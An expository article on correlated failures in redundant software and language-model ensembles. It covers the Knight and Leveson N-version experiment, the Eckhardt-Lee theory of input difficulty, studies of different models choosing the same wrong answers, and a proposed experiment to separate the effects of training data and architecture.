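The harm from a joint failure depends on how the systems work together. In a vote, three or more systems answer and the software takes the majority's answer. In a comparison, two systems answer and the software acts only if they agree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two comparison systems from the 1980s. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. Both had a safe state to fall back on. In a takeover, the second system runs only after a check detects that the first has failed.

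The table applies this to the two systems that each fail on 1% of inputs. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the systems give the same wrong answer in 40% of the cases where both fail, and that the check before a takeover detects 90% of the first system's failures.

| In 10,000 cases | Independent failures | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems wrong | 1 | 60 |
| Exactly one system wrong | 198 | 80 |
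| Comparison: wrong answers accepted | 0.4 | 24 |
| Takeover: failures that remain | 11 | 64 |

Most failures that remain after a takeover are ones the check missed if the two systems fail independently, but cases where both systems fail if their failures overlap by 60%. A better check would therefore help more than a better second system when failures are independent. The overlap also reduces the number of disagreements from 199 to about 116, so a low rate of disagreement is weak evidence that two systems are reliable.

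Routers, which send each question to one of several models, have a similar limit. Even a router that always picked a model with the correct answer when there was one would fail on questions that all the models get wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson published a test of this idea in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one carefully debugged specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results on a test case differed from those of a separate,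 heavily tested version.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. One program from California failed on all 323 of the tests that one program from Virginia failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.5, where 2.33 was enough.

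Some programs failed on the same inputs because their programmers had made the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just zero.

The published counts also show how much redundancy helped. This table averages over all possible pairs and groups of three.

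| Failures per million tests | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs, at least two wrong | 37 | 1.1 |

A majority vote of three programs failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that these figures are averages. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a buyer of one particular group may not get the average gain.

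Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the program was small, that the student programmers had followed no strict development process, and that a better process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

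Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that programs can fail together without having identical faults. Some of the joint failures in their experiment came from mistakes in unrelated parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, had tested independence and rejected it. Their case on independence is strong. They never claimed that redundancy was useless, and Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment with professional programmers in which a second program masked about 70% of the first one's failures.

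Language models have revived interest in the method by making extra versions cheap to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a vote among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models achieved less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent. The result depended far more on which models the researchers combined than on the programming language or the prompt.

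### Why hard inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a mathematical explanation for why separately written programs fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program for the task fails on input x. On a given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

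The first term is the figure for independent failures. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1 input in 60 is hard, 60% of all programs fail on any hard input, and no program fails on the others. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average, and two programs both fail on 60 in 10,000, as in the overlapping case above. Their failures overlap this much even though neither program was copied from the other, because one program's failure means the input is hard, which makes the other's failure likely too. A majority vote of three such programs would fail on 108 inputs in 10,000, slightly more than the 100 for one program, because most programs are wrong on the hard inputs.

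An extension by Littlewood and Miller allows two development methods, A and B, to find different inputs hard. The probability that both fail is then

(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the best theoretical argument for combining different architectures. It should apply where their weaknesses differ by design, as with Mamba, which tends to lose details in long texts, and transformers, which tend to lose track of swapped objects. It gives no reason to expect that combining them would help with a question about a birthday that appears in neither model's training text.

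### The same wrong answers from different models

In a 2025 study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues compared 349 open models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that includes commercial systems, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. This overlap makes voting among models and comparing their answers less reliable, because both methods fail when the models agree on a wrong answer. These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question.

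Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with agreement. In the set of 349 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures agreed on about 40% of their shared errors. A shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points and a shared company 6.6. Agreement also rose with accuracy, even when the models shared neither. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, predicted agreement rose by 5 points, and at two standard deviations it rose by 14. On HELM, one standard deviation added nearly 14 points.

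Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel and colleagues, who devised the CAPA measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both groups studied how shared mistakes affect language models that grade other models. In Kim and colleagues' tests, these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company.

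Part of the agreement may come from the questions. Weak models miss many questions for different reasons, while strong models miss mostly the hardest or most misleading ones. Errors in the answer key also make up a larger share of apparent mistakes as models improve. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, they account for about 5% of the apparent mistakes when a model is marked wrong on 40% of questions, but half when it is marked wrong on 4%.

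In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer on seven questions. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. But these cases were exceptional. On the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, the most popular wrong answer usually attracted far more of the models than the roughly 23% expected by chance. Bradley also found that on three of nine questions, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer in over 99% of 1,200 tries, so repeating the question would not have exposed those errors.

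More recent models still share errors, but choosing a varied group reduces the overlap a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers. To measure how differently two models write, they tested how much a compression program could shorten one model's answers by using the other's, after correcting for length and the characters used. Less shortening meant a greater difference. Pairs that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

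Tieman and Markou then used this measure to choose groups of five models. Under a majority vote, the most varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The number of questions that all five got wrong fell by only 0.39 per 100. When they required four of the five to agree, the varied groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered. Choosing models this way removed about a tenth of the errors under a majority vote, while moving up one safety integrity level would require removing nine tenths.

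### What "architecture" means in these data

Kim and colleagues define "architecture" as the software class that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists for each model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. Nearly all of these classes are transformers that differ in details, so the 7.6-point effect in the study does not measure what happens when developers replace attention. Models with the same label also often share ancestry. Many of the Qwen2 models are modified copies of a few base models from Alibaba, so they share training data and many of their trained weights.

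The labels can also hide differences in training or create differences in name only. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model is labeled Llama, although DeepSeek trained it separately. A copy of InternLM2.5 converted to Llama's format is also labeled Llama, while another model from the same series keeps its own label.

Only one of the 349 models, Falcon3-Mamba-7B, is identifiably not a transformer. It appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs, or 0.6%. The HELM set includes three versions of Jamba, which combines Mamba and attention layers, but Kim and colleagues' HELM analysis does not include architecture. Their results show that models with different labels and developers share many errors, but provide almost no evidence about whether a state-space, diffusion or recursive model would share them.

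### Tests across different kinds of network

Sadi and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, between Pythia and Mamba. Both models missed nearly all of the hard factual questions, so their responses to planted falsehoods are more informative. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated 650 of 666 falsehoods, and Mamba repeated 560 of those 650. Comparing the two models' answers would have exposed only 14% of Pythia's errors. At 1.4 billion parameters, the reported totals imply that it would have exposed at least 71%. The architectures were the same at both sizes, so knowing that only one model uses attention is a poor guide to how well one can check the other.

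Other comparisons don't show how often the models fail on the same questions. In Guo and Tan's test of short factual questions, the diffusion model Dream was wrong on about 67% of questions and the conventional model Qwen on about 73%. Given these rates, the two models could have failed on the same questions anywhere from 40% to 67% of the time, and the figure would be about 49% if their errors were independent. Finding the actual overlap requires comparing their answers to each question.

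*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared the internal vectors of Mamba and four transformers. On one set of test items, a similarity measure based on which items lie closest together averaged 39% between transformers and 23% between Mamba and a transformer, compared with 0.6% expected by chance. Mamba thus represents the material much as transformers do, though less closely than they match one another. The study did not measure errors, and two models with similar vectors may still answer differently.

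Hybrid models get some benefit from combining architectures without running separate systems. On a task from Merrill, Li and colleagues that combined state tracking with lookup, the hybrid did well at lengths where the transformer and the recurrent model both got worse, so a router choosing between those two would probably not have matched it. But a hybrid gives only one answer, so there is no second answer to compare it with.

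### Shared data or shared design

When models make the same errors because they lack a fact, shared data is the more likely cause, since a model cannot recall a fact that was not in its training data. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, AI companies train on overlapping public text, build models from common bases or from each other's outputs, and test them on the same benchmarks. Tieman and Markou suspect that similar data, architectures and training methods explain why they found so little variety among models from 20 providers.

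Later training can change a model's errors even when the architecture stays the same, though the evidence here is a single example from Bradley's data. The assistant version of Llama 3 70B made noticeably different mistakes from all the other models. The base version, which has the same architecture, did not stand out, and neither did the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B. Bradley suggests pairing the Llama 3 assistant with another model when a user wants a relatively independent answer.

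The design probably matters more for errors that arise while a model processes its input. The failures on swapped objects and long texts follow from how the networks work, and more varied training data would not give Mamba a larger memory.

A system that fails on one input will sometimes succeed on a slightly altered version of it. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment that reran some of Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly altered versions of inputs on which they had failed. The second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Ren and Liu used the same idea when they raised HRM's score by relabelling Sudoku puzzles. Engineers can try altering inputs before paying for a second architecture.

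A proof checker differs from a language model more than any neural network does, because it follows explicit rules and learns nothing from text. Both can still fail on the same input if the specification is wrong.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies measures how often frontier-sized models of different families fail on the same inputs. To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers could collect two bodies of text that cover similar subjects but do not overlap. They would train a transformer, a hybrid and a diffusion model twice on each body of text, using different random starting values each time. All twelve models would then receive the same assistant training and use about the same computation per answer.

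Two models trained separately on the same text with the same architecture would show how much overlap in errors is normal. Comparing that baseline with pairs that differ only in text, and with pairs that differ only in architecture, would show how much each matters. If most shared errors disappeared when the text changed but not when the architecture changed, a company that wanted an independent checker should spend on different training data.

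The researchers should report separate results for rare facts, state tracking, long documents and planted falsehoods, because an average could hide large differences. They would also need to verify the answer keys. If two models each had a 1% error rate, 10,000 questions would produce about one joint failure if their errors were independent and about 60 with the overlap assumed earlier. Distinguishing a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions.

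Training twelve frontier-sized models would be very expensive, but parts of the question are much cheaper to study. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) describes three models with public weights and 8 billion parameters each: a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2. Researchers could run all three on the same questions and count how often they fail together. They could also use HELM's published answers to compare the errors of the Jamba hybrids with those of dozens of transformers, without running any model.

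Even the full experiment would not be enough for the strictest requirements. If two systems each failed once in 10,000 cases and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million cases. Supporting a rate that low would take about 300 million trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli described this obstacle for life-critical software.
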